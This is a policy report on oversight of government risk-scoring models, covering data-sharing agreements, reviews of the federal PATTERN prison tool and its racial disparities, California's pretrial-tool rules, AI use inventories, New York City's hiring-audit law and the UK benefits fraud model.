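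These rules don't cover the fictional county's pretrial tool, because it has nothing to do with federal benefits or payrolls, but they could well cover a state agency that used federal records to predict which benefit claims were wrong.

Each federal agency that takes part in a match has a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, including any inspector general. The board must approve the agreement, and the agency must estimate the costs and benefits. Under the 1988 act, as the U.S. Congress passed it, the agency then sends copies of the agreement to two congressional committees and makes it available to the public, and the agreement can't take effect for 30 days. The board sets the agreement's length, up to 18 months. In the last three months of that term, the board can renew it for up to 12 more months if the program is unchanged and the agencies certify that they have complied with the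 agreement.

The maximum is therefore 30 months. Suppose a state benefits agency wants to know whether its model correctly predicts overpayments within 36 months, and its matching agreement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Agreement expires | June 30, 2028 |
| Renewed agreement expires | June 30, 2029 |
| Follow-up ends for people scored on the first day | December 31, 2029 |
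| Follow-up ends for everyone scored in 2027 | December 31, 2030 |

The agency would need a new agreement, because the renewed one would expire six months before even the first people scored had completed their follow-up. With a 12-month follow-up, a report on a full year of cases would take 30 months, as it does in the fictional county, and would only just fit within the renewed agreement.

The agencies can still do the match under a second agreement, because an agreement only has to be in force when they exchange and compare records. A match in early 2031 could cover everyone scored in 2027, but only if the agency still had their scores and identifying details, so the first agreement has to allow the agency to keep them. Retraining may cause a problem sooner, because adding a data field could count as a change to the program and rule out the simple renewal. Agencies do renew these agreements.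 For example, the Department of Justice's *Computer Matching Agreements and Notices* page lists a 2023 agreement between the Federal Bureau of Prisons and the Department of Veterans Affairs with a renewal in 2024.

An agency might hope to avoid all this through the exemption for research. The Privacy Act, in the text that the Department of Justice publishes, excludes matches that support a research or statistical project if the specific data may not be used to make decisions about the rights, benefits or privileges of specific individuals. (Pilot matches have a similar exemption, but EPA's *Computer Matching Agreement Procedure* (2015) forbids them without the board's express approval.)

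Revalidation fits the research exemption fairly well, because the agency matches old scores with later outcomes, publishes the error rates and decides nothing about anyone in the file. Retraining is a doubtful fit, because the purpose of the match is to produce a tool for deciding claims, and some of the people in the training file will probably claim again. Defenders of retraining could argue that each record changes the model's weights only slightly and that the agency will decide future claims on the claimants' own facts, but it would still take a generous reading to call the work a research project. The exemption clearly doesn't apply if the agency also feeds the matched records into the model as facts about current claimants.

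An agency that wants to use the exemption for retraining should get a written opinion from its Data Integrity Board and publish it. Ortiz reports that GAO found agencies interpreting the act's scope differently, partly because the guidance was unclear.

The exemption would also remove useful protections. Under the act, an agency must verify matched information before it cuts or denies someone's benefits, and the person must have a chance to contest it. An exempt agency would still need permission to disclose the records. Agencies often rely on the Privacy Act's "routine use" exception for that, but GAO's panel warned that this exception could let them use data in AI more extensively than intended.

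The 18-month limit is too short for monitoring a model, but the regular review is worth copying. A state or county could sign an agreement for several years and still have a board check every year that the agencies are complying.

### The UK code and the Manchester agreement

The UK has no equivalent time limit. The Information Commissioner's statutory data-sharing code took effect in October 2021, before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the law behind it. The code recommends a written agreement but doesn't require one. Its suggested contents are much like AISP's, including the purpose, legal basis, data, security, retention and deletion. It calls for organizations to review their arrangements regularly but doesn't set a date. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *National Data Sharing Guidance*, written for the criminal justice system, also covers how often to share data and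 what to do when an agency rejects a request.

An agreement that the Ministry of Justice signed with Greater Manchester Police in May 2023 shows how much the wording matters. The ministry wanted to find out whether its own data, national police records and local police records could improve predictions of who will commit homicide. The details became public because Statewatch, a UK civil liberties charity, obtained the agreement and related papers through freedom of information requests.

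Statewatch reports that the agreement covered data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. It says the ministry expected "health markers", such as records of mental illness, addiction and self-harm, to predict homicide well. The charity calls the project a murder prediction system and wants the ministry to stop it.

The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), its reply to the first request, describes the work as research only. The ministry wrote that it would not use the results on individuals and had no plans to give predictions to police forces. It also wrote that everyone in the study had at least one conviction before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment, and that it had obtained police data only on these people.

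The two accounts of who is in the data may be partly compatible. GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers* reports that the agreement's list of data includes the age at which a person first appeared as a victim. A man convicted in 2012 may have been a victim of domestic violence as a boy, so a file containing only convicted people could still hold a great deal about victims. That would explain the victim records without contradicting the ministry. It wouldn't support Statewatch's broader claim that the data covered people who had never been convicted. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reports that officials deny that claim. An agreement should define the people in the file separately from the facts it holds about them.

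The purpose is also less clear than "research only" suggests. The aims in the ministry's reply include evidence for improving risk assessment of serious crime, and Statewatch found a reference in the papers to "future operationalisation". A research project can affect no one directly and still be the first step toward a tool that affects people directly. A good purpose clause would cover that next step, for example by requiring a new agreement and a public notice before anyone used the models or their findings in a working tool.

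The ministry's *Full Risk Assessment* included a partial safeguard of this kind. Any further analysis of the police data would need a new data protection impact assessment, and staff would delete the raw police data and "any derivatives" at the end of the project. As with the AISP template, it is unclear whether a fitted model counts as a derivative. Staff also planned to save all their code so that others could audit and reproduce the work, but nobody can reproduce a model from code alone once the data have been deleted.

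The data was to be deleted when the project ended, but the end date moved. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice expected to finish by December 31, 2024. In October 2024 the ministry said in a second reply, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), that it had carried out no internal review. In April 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the government was still studying whether it could develop such a program. A fixed deletion date, with any extension published, would have been a better safeguard than a promise to delete the data when the work was done.

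The risk assessment rated the chance that the public would disagree with the project's aim as "rare", the lowest possible rating, partly because the Prime Minister's office had commissioned the project. Publishing the agreement at signing would have tested that view two years earlier. US matching agreements must be available to the public, and there's little reason to hold an agreement about predicting crime to a lower standard.

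### An outline agreement for the fictional county

This outline covers the state justice department's arrest records, which take longest to reach the county. The agreements with the sheriff, probation and the court could follow the same pattern with different fields and dates.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Parties and authority | State justice department and county data office, with the statute that permits the transfer and a named contact on each side |
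| Purpose | Revalidation, recalibration and retraining of the pretrial tool, and public reports on it; no use in supervising, investigating or arresting anyone in the file |
| People | Everyone the tool has scored since January 1, 2022 |
| Fields | Names and identifiers for matching; dates and charges for all arrests and citations, including the arrest that led to booking |
| Delivery | By the 15th of each month; if a delivery is 30 days late, the county tells the oversight body |
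| Changes | 90 days' notice of new codes or systems, with a conversion table and a sample file |
| Linkage | The data office does the matching and publishes the share of failed matches in each group |
| Security | Encrypted transfer, named staff, breach reports within 24 hours |
| Sealed and corrected records | A list with every delivery; the county updates live scoring within five days and the next training file |
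| Retention | Five years from release, with names stored separately |
| Audit | The oversight body and any expert it appoints may inspect the linked records and repeat the analysis |
| Publication | No public figure based on fewer than 15 people; full figures to the oversight body in confidence; the state has 15 days to comment but no veto |
| Companies | Access only under a contract with the same limits; no use in other products; no access to test data |
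| Cost | The county pays for the state's extra staff time, up to a yearly limit |
| Term | Seven years, with a yearly compliance review; talks on renewal start 12 months before the end |
| Termination | 12 months' notice, or immediately for serious misuse |
| Fitted models | The county may use the current version for 12 months after the last delivery and keep a locked copy while people can still challenge its scores; after misuse, it stops using the version at once |

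Seven years is long enough to retrain the tool once and test the new version on a full year of releases. On the earlier timetable, where arrest records arrive once a year, the data for that test arrive in June of year 6.

The state will probably resist the monthly deliveries most, since they create work for its staff and bring the department little benefit. If the county has to give something up, it could accept quarterly deliveries, which would delay an alarm by a couple of months at most. Giving up the notice of changed codes would be worse, because the county could then recalibrate its tool to an error in the data.

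## What happened where the law required regular review?

Two US laws require officials to keep testing tools that affect how long people stay in jail or prison. The First Step Act of 2018 requires a yearly public review of the federal prison risk tool, and California's SB 36 of 2019 requires pretrial tools to be tested at least every three years.

The federal reviewers found serious errors within a year of the tool's launch, and the Justice Department replaced the faulty weights 15 months after the reviewers reported them. By August 2024 the department had still not corrected the tool's uneven accuracy across racial groups, and the time between reviews was increasing. In California the bigger problem was missing data, and counties in the state's pilot could not have reweighted a tool that tested badly.

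### How the federal tool affects release dates

The federal tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), has four points-based scales, which predict general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. General recidivism means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offenses other than impaired driving. Violent recidivism means an arrest for a violent act in the same period. Each scale sorts people into minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses the higher of a person's general and violent risk levels.

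The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), published by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, lists the points for every item. On the general scale, a 35-year-old man with a high school diploma, eight criminal history points, an untreated drug problem and no record of violence, escapes or misconduct in prison gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 43 puts him at medium risk, which runs from 40 to 54. Completing residential drug treatment would take off 4 points and turning 41 would take off 7, and either would move him to low risk.

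The line between low and medium risk matters most. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programs. Those at minimum or low risk earn another 5 days if their risk hasn't risen over two assessments. The extra credit comes to about 60 days over a year of continuous participation.

### Four reviews at growing intervals

The First Step Act requires a yearly review of its risk assessment tool for prisoners, and the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) quotes the requirement in full. Each review must validate the tool statistically, check that it relies on factors a prisoner can change, and compare recidivism rates among prisoners with the same classification to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups.

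The titles of the reviews suggest one for every year from 2020 to 2023. The publication dates are less regular. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), for example, came out in March 2023. (The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2019 ended in September 2019.)

| Review published | Months since the last one | People tested | Fiscal year of release | AUC |
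|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | – | None | – | – |
| December 2021 | 11 | 155,061 | 2014 to 2017 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| March 2023 | 15 | 37,874 | 2018 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| August 2024 | 17 | 40,293 | 2019 | 0.745 to 0.776 |

A three-year follow-up period makes old data unavoidable, but it doesn't explain the growing delay between the end of follow-up and publication. The December 2021 review came out about 15 months after follow-up of its newest cohort ended, and the August 2024 review came out about 23 months after. The first people in the 2024 review had left prison in October 2018, almost six years before publication.

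In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no PATTERN review after August 2024. A September 2024 report on the page has a nearly identical title but covers SPARC-13, the Bureau's separate system for assessing what help prisoners need. Based on this record, the department published no review of PATTERN in 2022 or 2025. The Attorney General's newest annual report to Congress on the Act was from June 2024.

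In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to run its First Step Act work and monitor compliance with the statute. The announcement doesn't mention PATTERN or its yearly review. The Attorney General must review the tool, so the new office may have no part in the review.

### Errors that an accuracy test had missed

The National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, in August 2020, seven months after prison staff began using PATTERN. Hester and Labrecque started with the developers' data and code, and by the fall they had found two kinds of error.

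The simpler errors were four misprints in the published scoring rules, which the Bureau had copied into its forms. Three gave items the wrong points. The women's violent scale doubled the points for criminal history, so a woman with the longest record got 20 points instead of 10, and medium risk began at 20. The men's violent scale doubled the points for recent serious misconduct, and the women's general scale halved them. The fourth misprint set the cut-off for minimum risk on the men's general scale two points too high.

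The other kind of error was in the data used to set the weights. The developers had measured a person's age at release, but staff score people on their age at assessment. Eleven other items had the same problem with dates. The developers' code also counted joining a program as completing it, and counted each day of work in the prison industries program as a separate completed course. People who had finished both residential and nonresidential drug treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind.

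A regression estimates all its weights together, so one badly measured item can distort the weights of the others. When the researchers corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed. The developers' own accuracy test did not reveal the problem. Its AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 are good for a tool of this kind, but the developers had built the test data with the same faulty code.

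Haste probably contributed. Congress had allowed 210 days from enactment to develop and release the system, and a government shutdown took up part of that time.

Hester and Labrecque postponed the validation until the department had corrected PATTERN, so the first yearly review included no test of accuracy. It was still arguably the most useful of the four reviews, because it led to the only change in the tool's weights since it went into use.

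### Fifteen months to new weights

The first review, published on January 20, 2021, said the Bureau would reassess 14,170 people. An amended review reduced the number to 1,745. The larger figure was everyone in custody whose risk level would change under the corrected weights, which the researchers called provisional version 1.3. The Attorney General had not approved that version, so the Bureau fixed only the misprints, which had changed the risk levels of the 1,745. It was to finish reassessing them by February 28, 2021.

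The researchers had compared the two sets of weights on all 130,669 people in custody on November 28, 2020. The new weights would have moved about 5,500 of them between low and medium risk. The delay put 2,893 people at a disadvantage because the old weights rated them medium instead of low, and it helped another 2,585 whom the old weights rated low instead of medium.

The department replied that nobody had lost credits because of the wrong levels, since the pandemic had stopped people from taking part in the programs that earn them. That is a fair point about credits, but the Bureau was also using PATTERN at the time as one of several factors in choosing people for home confinement, and a wrong level could have counted against someone in that decision.

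There were good reasons to wait. The department wanted to consult outside groups and the Independent Review Committee, an expert panel that the Act created. The Bureau also used the time to rebuild the dataset from better sources. If it had adopted the provisional weights in January 2021, it would have had to change people's scores again when the final weights were ready.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* presented the finished version 1.3 in December 2021 and recommended it. The department adopted it in April 2022. The refit and consultation had taken 11 months, and approval took four more.

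Version 1.3 was more a correction of the original tool than an update, because its new weights still came from old records. The researchers fitted it to 150,592 people released between October 2008 and September 2013, the same years that the original developers had used. When the Bureau adopted it, even the most recently released of these people had left prison more than eight years earlier.

Keeping the same years made it easier to see what the corrections had changed. But the department already had three-year outcomes for everyone released up to September 2017, and the prison population had shifted. Among people released in fiscal 2017, 36% had at least one misconduct report, compared with 26% in the training data. The share with a sex offense conviction had risen from 6.9% to 10.2%. The researchers could have fitted the model to releases up to 2016 and tested it on 2017 releases.

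### Scores that staff calculated by hand

The second review also reported a problem with the PATTERN forms that staff filled in by hand until August 2021. When the Bureau's research office recalculated everyone's level by computer, more than 20% of the people in custody on November 28, 2020 had a different level from the one staff had recorded. That is over 26,000 people, compared with 14,170 for the faulty weights and 1,745 for the misprints.

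The Bureau couldn't easily find the cause because staff had entered only the final level in the computer system, without the total score or the points for each item. Its researchers had to collect a sample of paper forms from regional offices. Mistakes were most common in complicated items, such as misconduct reports and completed programs, but staff occasionally got simple ones wrong too.

The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, which made it faster, cheaper and more consistent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in a statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022) that errors in PATTERN had misclassified tens of thousands of people. The Bureau's figures support this claim.

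None of the validation studies could have found this problem, because they use scores that a computer calculates afterwards from the Bureau's records. Their AUCs measure how PATTERN would have performed if staff had made no mistakes. An agency that scores people by hand needs to check the recorded scores separately and store the points for every item.

Automation did not remove every discrepancy. The Bureau's software counts prisoners on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course as enrolled, but the researchers built and tested the scales assuming they weren't. On the general scales, this changes a man's score by 1 point and a woman's by 3. Both the 2023 and 2024 reviews reported this discrepancy.

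### What the 2024 review found

The fourth review began with 42,717 people released in fiscal 2019 who had no other agency waiting to detain them and were not known to have died within three years. The researchers left out 2,424 of them, mostly people who had entered prison before September 2006, because the Bureau recorded some of the necessary facts differently before then. Within three years of release, 44.8% of the remaining 40,293 had been arrested again or returned to federal custody, and 17.2% had been arrested for violence.

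The general scales had AUCs of 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women, and the violent scales had AUCs of 0.770 and 0.745. Among men, the three-year rate of general recidivism rose from 9.6% at minimum risk to 31.4% at low, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high.

These figures support the claim that PATTERN ranks people well, but it still gets many individuals wrong. Of the men rated medium or high risk on the violent scale, 68% had no violent arrest in the next three years. The women's scales had the opposite weakness, since 64% of the women who returned to custody or had a new arrest had been rated minimum or low risk on the general scale.

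The National Institute of Justice's reviewers also tested whether changes in people's scores during their sentences were related to reoffending. Between their first and last assessments, men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average, and aging accounted for only 2.4 of those points. Men whose risk level had fallen had a recidivism rate of 35.5%, compared with 47.4% for those who stayed at the same level and 64.8% for those who moved up. This is good evidence that the later score is more informative than the first. It doesn't show that prison programs reduce reoffending, because people who were already less likely to reoffend may be more likely to finish them.

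### Uneven accuracy across racial groups

The reviewers tested for racial bias by comparing outcomes for people of different races who had the same score. The table gives each group's average difference in recidivism from White people of the same sex on the general scales, in percentage points. A negative number means the group had less recidivism than White people with the same scores, so PATTERN overstated the group's risk relative to that of White people.

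| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women | Native American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | −0.5 | −5.8 | −2.1 | −5.8 | +13.7 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −7.1 | −3.6 | −5.3 | +15.3 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −6.4 | −3.2 | −4.4 | +14.1 |
| 2018 | −5.0 | −6.9 | −6.0 | −4.6 | +11.4 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −7.9 | −4.3 | −4.4 | +12.5 |

For Black men, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6.6 points in five years, while the AUC hardly changed. This looks like drift, since each cohort was further in time from the training data. The reviewers suggest that changes in each group's arrest rates may have contributed. Changes over time can't fully explain the results for Black women, because the tool overstated their risk from the beginning.

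The 2024 review also found overprediction for Asian people, with a gap of 9.3 points for men and 9.9 points for women. The cohort contained only 96 Asian women, so the gap for women could be due to chance.

The review's appendix contains the data needed to compare people with the same classification, as the Act requires. These are the three-year general recidivism rates for men released in fiscal 2019.

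| Risk level on the general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low risk on this scale were as likely to return to custody or be arrested again as Black men rated medium risk, but only the men rated low risk could earn the extra credits. Missing records may partly explain this. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrests to the national police database, so some Native American prisoners probably had longer criminal histories than their scores reflected.

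The averages also understate the bias where it does the most harm. In the second review, the gaps on the women's general scale were widest in the middle of the range, around the line between low and medium risk. At a score of 35, where medium risk then began, the recidivism rate was about 54% for White women and 44% for Black and Hispanic women, a gap of about 10 points, compared with an average gap of under 6 points.

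### Why the bias was hard to remove

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice's consultants tried to reduce the racial differences by changing the points. They looked for the item that contributed most to the differences, adjusted its points, refitted the model and repeated the process. This narrowed some gaps, but it isn't a workable method for five groups, because a change that helps one can harm another. For example, the violent scale for men understated the risk of Black men, by 4.9 points in the latest cohort, while the general scale overstated it.

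Separate scales for each race would probably predict more accurately. But they would treat people differently because of their race, and so might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Even a tool with no gap at any score would look unfair by other measures, because no imperfect tool can equalize every measure of fairness when groups have different overall rates of recidivism. Among men in the 2024 review who had no recidivism, the general scale had rated 41% of Black men medium or high, compared with 19% of White men. The inability to equalize every measure doesn't excuse the gaps in the first table, which the reviewers called their leading concern. The Act requires the department to reduce the disparities it finds "to the greatest extent possible".

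The Attorney General made a quicker change in April 2022, when he approved version 1.3. He raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general scales, from 35 to 39 points for women. More people could then earn the extra credits, and a larger share of those eligible were from minority groups. The National Institute of Justice's 2023 review reports that racial disparities in eligibility shrank for every group on both scales except Hispanic women, for whom the ratio stayed the same.

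The new line didn't bring predicted rates closer to observed ones, so it was not recalibration. A Black woman with 40 points was still rated medium risk, and was still less likely to have a new arrest than a White woman with 40 points. But the change took effect within four months of the review that described the problem, and nothing else the department tried had done as much by August 2024. The department consulted eight academic experts in 2022, held two public sessions that September and added a statistician to the review team in 2023, but none of this had led to a new version 28 months after the last one.

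### Arrests or convictions?

Several groups the department consulted wanted PATTERN to predict new convictions instead of arrests. The ACLU argues that arrests measure where and whom the police choose to stop as much as they measure crime, and that many arrests never lead to a conviction. It also objects to counting people who return to prison for breaking a rule of their supervision.

If the ACLU is right that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the general scales overpredict Black people's recidivism by more than the reviews show. Their measured recidivism is already lower than that of White people with the same scores, and it would still overstate how often they reoffend.

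The department had said in 2020 that it lacked the data to use convictions, and that counting arrests, as other federal agencies did, made comparison easier. In September 2023, the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether people leaving federal prisons were reconvicted. According to the National Institute of Justice, the project's completion date was unknown in August 2024. Reviewers can't test PATTERN against convictions, or refit it to predict them, until the results are ready.

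Convictions would also take longer to count, as they do in the British reoffending statistics.

The ACLU also proposed leaving out returns to federal custody for minor rule violations and publishing the effect. The Bureau could do this sooner, because it should already know why each person returned. The 2023 and 2024 reviews still counted every return.

### The first people scored in actual use

The reviews published so far cover only people who had left prison by September 2019, before PATTERN went into use in January 2020. The researchers worked out what each person's score would have been, so no official had acted on these scores. The next cohort, released between October 2019 and September 2020, would be the first to include people whose scores could have affected their release.

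That makes the missing review a significant loss, though its results would have been hard to interpret. The pandemic changed who left prison early, and lockdowns and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed whom the police arrested. Being released early because of a low score could also have affected how people later behaved.

A review of that cohort also could not show how well the current version, 1.3, works in practice, because staff had scored these people by hand using version 1.2, which contained misprints. Fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, was the first full year of releases after the Bureau adopted version 1.3, so the three-year follow-up for that year's releases ended in September 2026. If the review then takes 23 months, as in 2024, the results will appear in August 2028, more than six years after that adoption.

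### California's three-year rule

California faced a harder task because many local agencies run its pretrial tools. A draft of SB 36 would have required these agencies to validate a tool every six months, but the Legislature settled on at least once every three years.

Six months was too short. Even the fictional county would learn almost nothing about small groups in that time, and a smaller county might have paid for repeated studies that could detect only very serious problems.

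A three-year interval gives much better evidence but leaves a long time for a tool to go wrong. An agency could validate its tool just before a change like Alameda County's jump in court appearances, then legally go nearly three years without checking it again. A better rule would have required a short yearly check between full studies.

SB 36 requires the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to report each year on the outcomes of pretrial release and on possible bias in it. This statewide report can show that release rates differ between groups, but it can't replace a test of each county's tool.

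### Where California's data ran out

The yearly report depends on data from sheriffs, probation departments, courts and the state justice department, as do the fictional county's reviews. Losing any one of these sources causes a different problem. For example, nobody can test the tool without probation's scores, and if the state's arrest records are missing, someone arrested in the next county appears not to have been arrested.

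Only the courts in the state's pilot program could meet the reporting requirements, because the pilot had paid for a system to join these records. Most of California's 58 counties were not in the pilot.

Even the pilot's coverage shrank. Four counties stopped sending case-level data (a separate record for each person). Totals still show how many people a county released, but analysts can't use them to connect a person's score with what that person did later, so they can't calculate an AUC or check calibration. Los Angeles County, where about a quarter of Californians live, paused in January 2023, and figures without it are a poor guide to the whole state.

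About 66% of cases lacked a ZIP code, so neighborhoods can't be compared reliably, because the remaining third may not be typical. For example, people without a stable address are probably much more common among the cases with no ZIP code, and they may also find it harder to get to court.

No pilot county reweighted its tool during the program, because the rules allowed a county only to keep its tool unchanged or switch to another. This restriction was intended to keep results comparable during the trial, but it also prevented the validation studies from leading to the repair that PATTERN received.

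### How long each response took

| Problem | Response | Time from first report |
|---|---|---|
| PATTERN: misprinted points and cut-off | New forms and 1,745 reassessments | About a month |
| PATTERN: weights fitted to faulty data | Version 1.3 | 15 months |
| PATTERN: mistakes in scoring by hand | Automatic scoring | Fixed four months before the public report |
| PATTERN: uneven accuracy by race | Higher cut-offs after four months; no change to the scores | Unresolved after 32 months |
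| California pilot: a tool that fits local people badly | Switch to another tool; no reweighting allowed | No repair possible during the pilot |

The department moved fastest when the right answer was obvious. A misprint clearly had to be corrected, and the Bureau could automate its scoring without consulting anyone outside the department. The new weights needed consultation and the Attorney General's approval. The racial gaps have no agreed solution, and a better outcome measure depended on data the Bureau didn't yet have.

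The federal reviewers also had a much easier job than California's. One agency holds almost all the records that PATTERN uses, every federal prison uses the same tool, and one official can approve a new version for all of them. California had several tools and dozens of agencies, and any county that stopped sending its records left a gap in the data that the Judicial Council could not fill.

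## Do reporting duties get models corrected?

Reporting duties have made public bodies publish more about their models, but there is much less evidence that the reports lead to corrections. The clearest correction is PATTERN's new weights, which came from outside researchers who had the developers' data and code. In the other publicly documented cases, agencies published late, left tools out, changed a label or promised a fix that outsiders could not confirm.

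### The federal AI inventories

An executive order from the end of the first Trump administration requires US federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. According to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, the early lists were inconsistent and delayed, and contained some errors. The combined list had about 700 uses in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024.

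Agencies were due to post their 2025 lists of AI uses by December 2, 2025, but the administration moved the deadline to January 28, 2026, because of a 43-day government shutdown. The combined list, published in April, contained about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. More than a quarter of the increase came from NASA, whose list grew from 18 uses to 425. NASA said its actual use of AI had not changed much, and that it had started listing research projects it used to leave out.

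Only uses that an agency calls "high-impact" need the safeguards in memorandum M-25-21, so that label is the important entry for a model that affects people's rights. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The memorandum presumes that another 110 listed uses are high-impact, but agencies decided they were not, often because the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Some of those decisions were probably right, but agencies ruled out about one use for every four they accepted, which suggests that the loophole matters in practice.

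In April 2026, agencies had to apply the safeguards to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. Several edited their inventories around that time. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing the label ends the duty to apply the safeguards, even if the software stays the same.

The inventories are also a poor way to find out whether an agency has fixed anything. Agencies had retired about 9% of the listed uses, but an agency can drop a tool because a pilot ended or a contract ran out. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that some entries lack a permanent identifier, so nobody can reliably follow a tool from year to year if its name changes. Veterans Affairs published less about its risk management in 2025 than in 2024. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies,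 told FedScoop that the department might be taking as much care as before, but the missing detail gave her less confidence in it.

New York City has a similar weakness. A 2026 audit by the State Comptroller found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### New York City's yearly bias audits

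Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The law mainly affects private companies, but outsiders have checked compliance unusually closely.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Metcalf, Matias and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 373 employers for which they found no audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also notes, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they do use. An outsider who finds no audit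 therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or hiding something.

The State Comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. A regulator that starts from published reports can expect this problem, because the worst offenders may not publish any.

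Neither study measured whether a bad audit led an employer to fix its tool. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported *impact ratios* (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The tools may really have been that even. Employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools, which would count as a success for the law, or decided that the law didn't apply to them, which would count as a failure. The published audits would look the same in both cases.

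### The UK benefits department's fraud model

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored these requests and sent the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay. Staff aren't told that the model made the referral.

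UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that an early study by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government for Parliament, mentioned some evidence of bias towards older claimants. DWP ran a fairness analysis in early 2024 but did not publish it, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. It said only, in its annual report, that the results raised no immediate concerns. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked to see the results in January 2025, and DWP briefed members privately in June, according to the NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The first published assessment came in July 2025, more than three years after the model went into use.

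That assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group, relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred the two groups' requests, and the second compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | DWP's reading |
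|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 for checks 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of the older group's referrals were mistaken. Older applicants were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to face a check that ended in approval. The typical delay was only a day, but the NAO notes that people also have to find and send extra evidence.

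DWP treats it as a good sign if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, which is a weak test. Staff refused advances to referred couples only about a quarter as often as to referred single claimants, which suggests that the model overestimates couples' risk. DWP called this a good outcome because the model also referred couples slightly less often. The test may be too harsh for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were about as accurate as anyone else's, although they were more than twice as likely to face a check that found nothing wrong. It would be more informative to compare refusal rates among people with the same score, as the PATTERN reviewers did for reoffending.

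The assessment also covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. DWP analyzes a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of people. Everyone gives a date of birth, but too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Nobody outside the department can tell from these figures whether the model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities fairly, so DWP's conclusion of "minimal concerns" was much broader than its evidence.

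DWP promised to retrain the model and test it again, and kept it running in the meantime. In December 2025 it published a standard transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in which it says it retrains the model when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. But DWP withheld the version, the training data and the data-sharing agreements from the record, so readers can't use it to check whether the promised retraining has happened. DWP also wrote to the committee in July 2026 about the model's effectiveness (letter listed in Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

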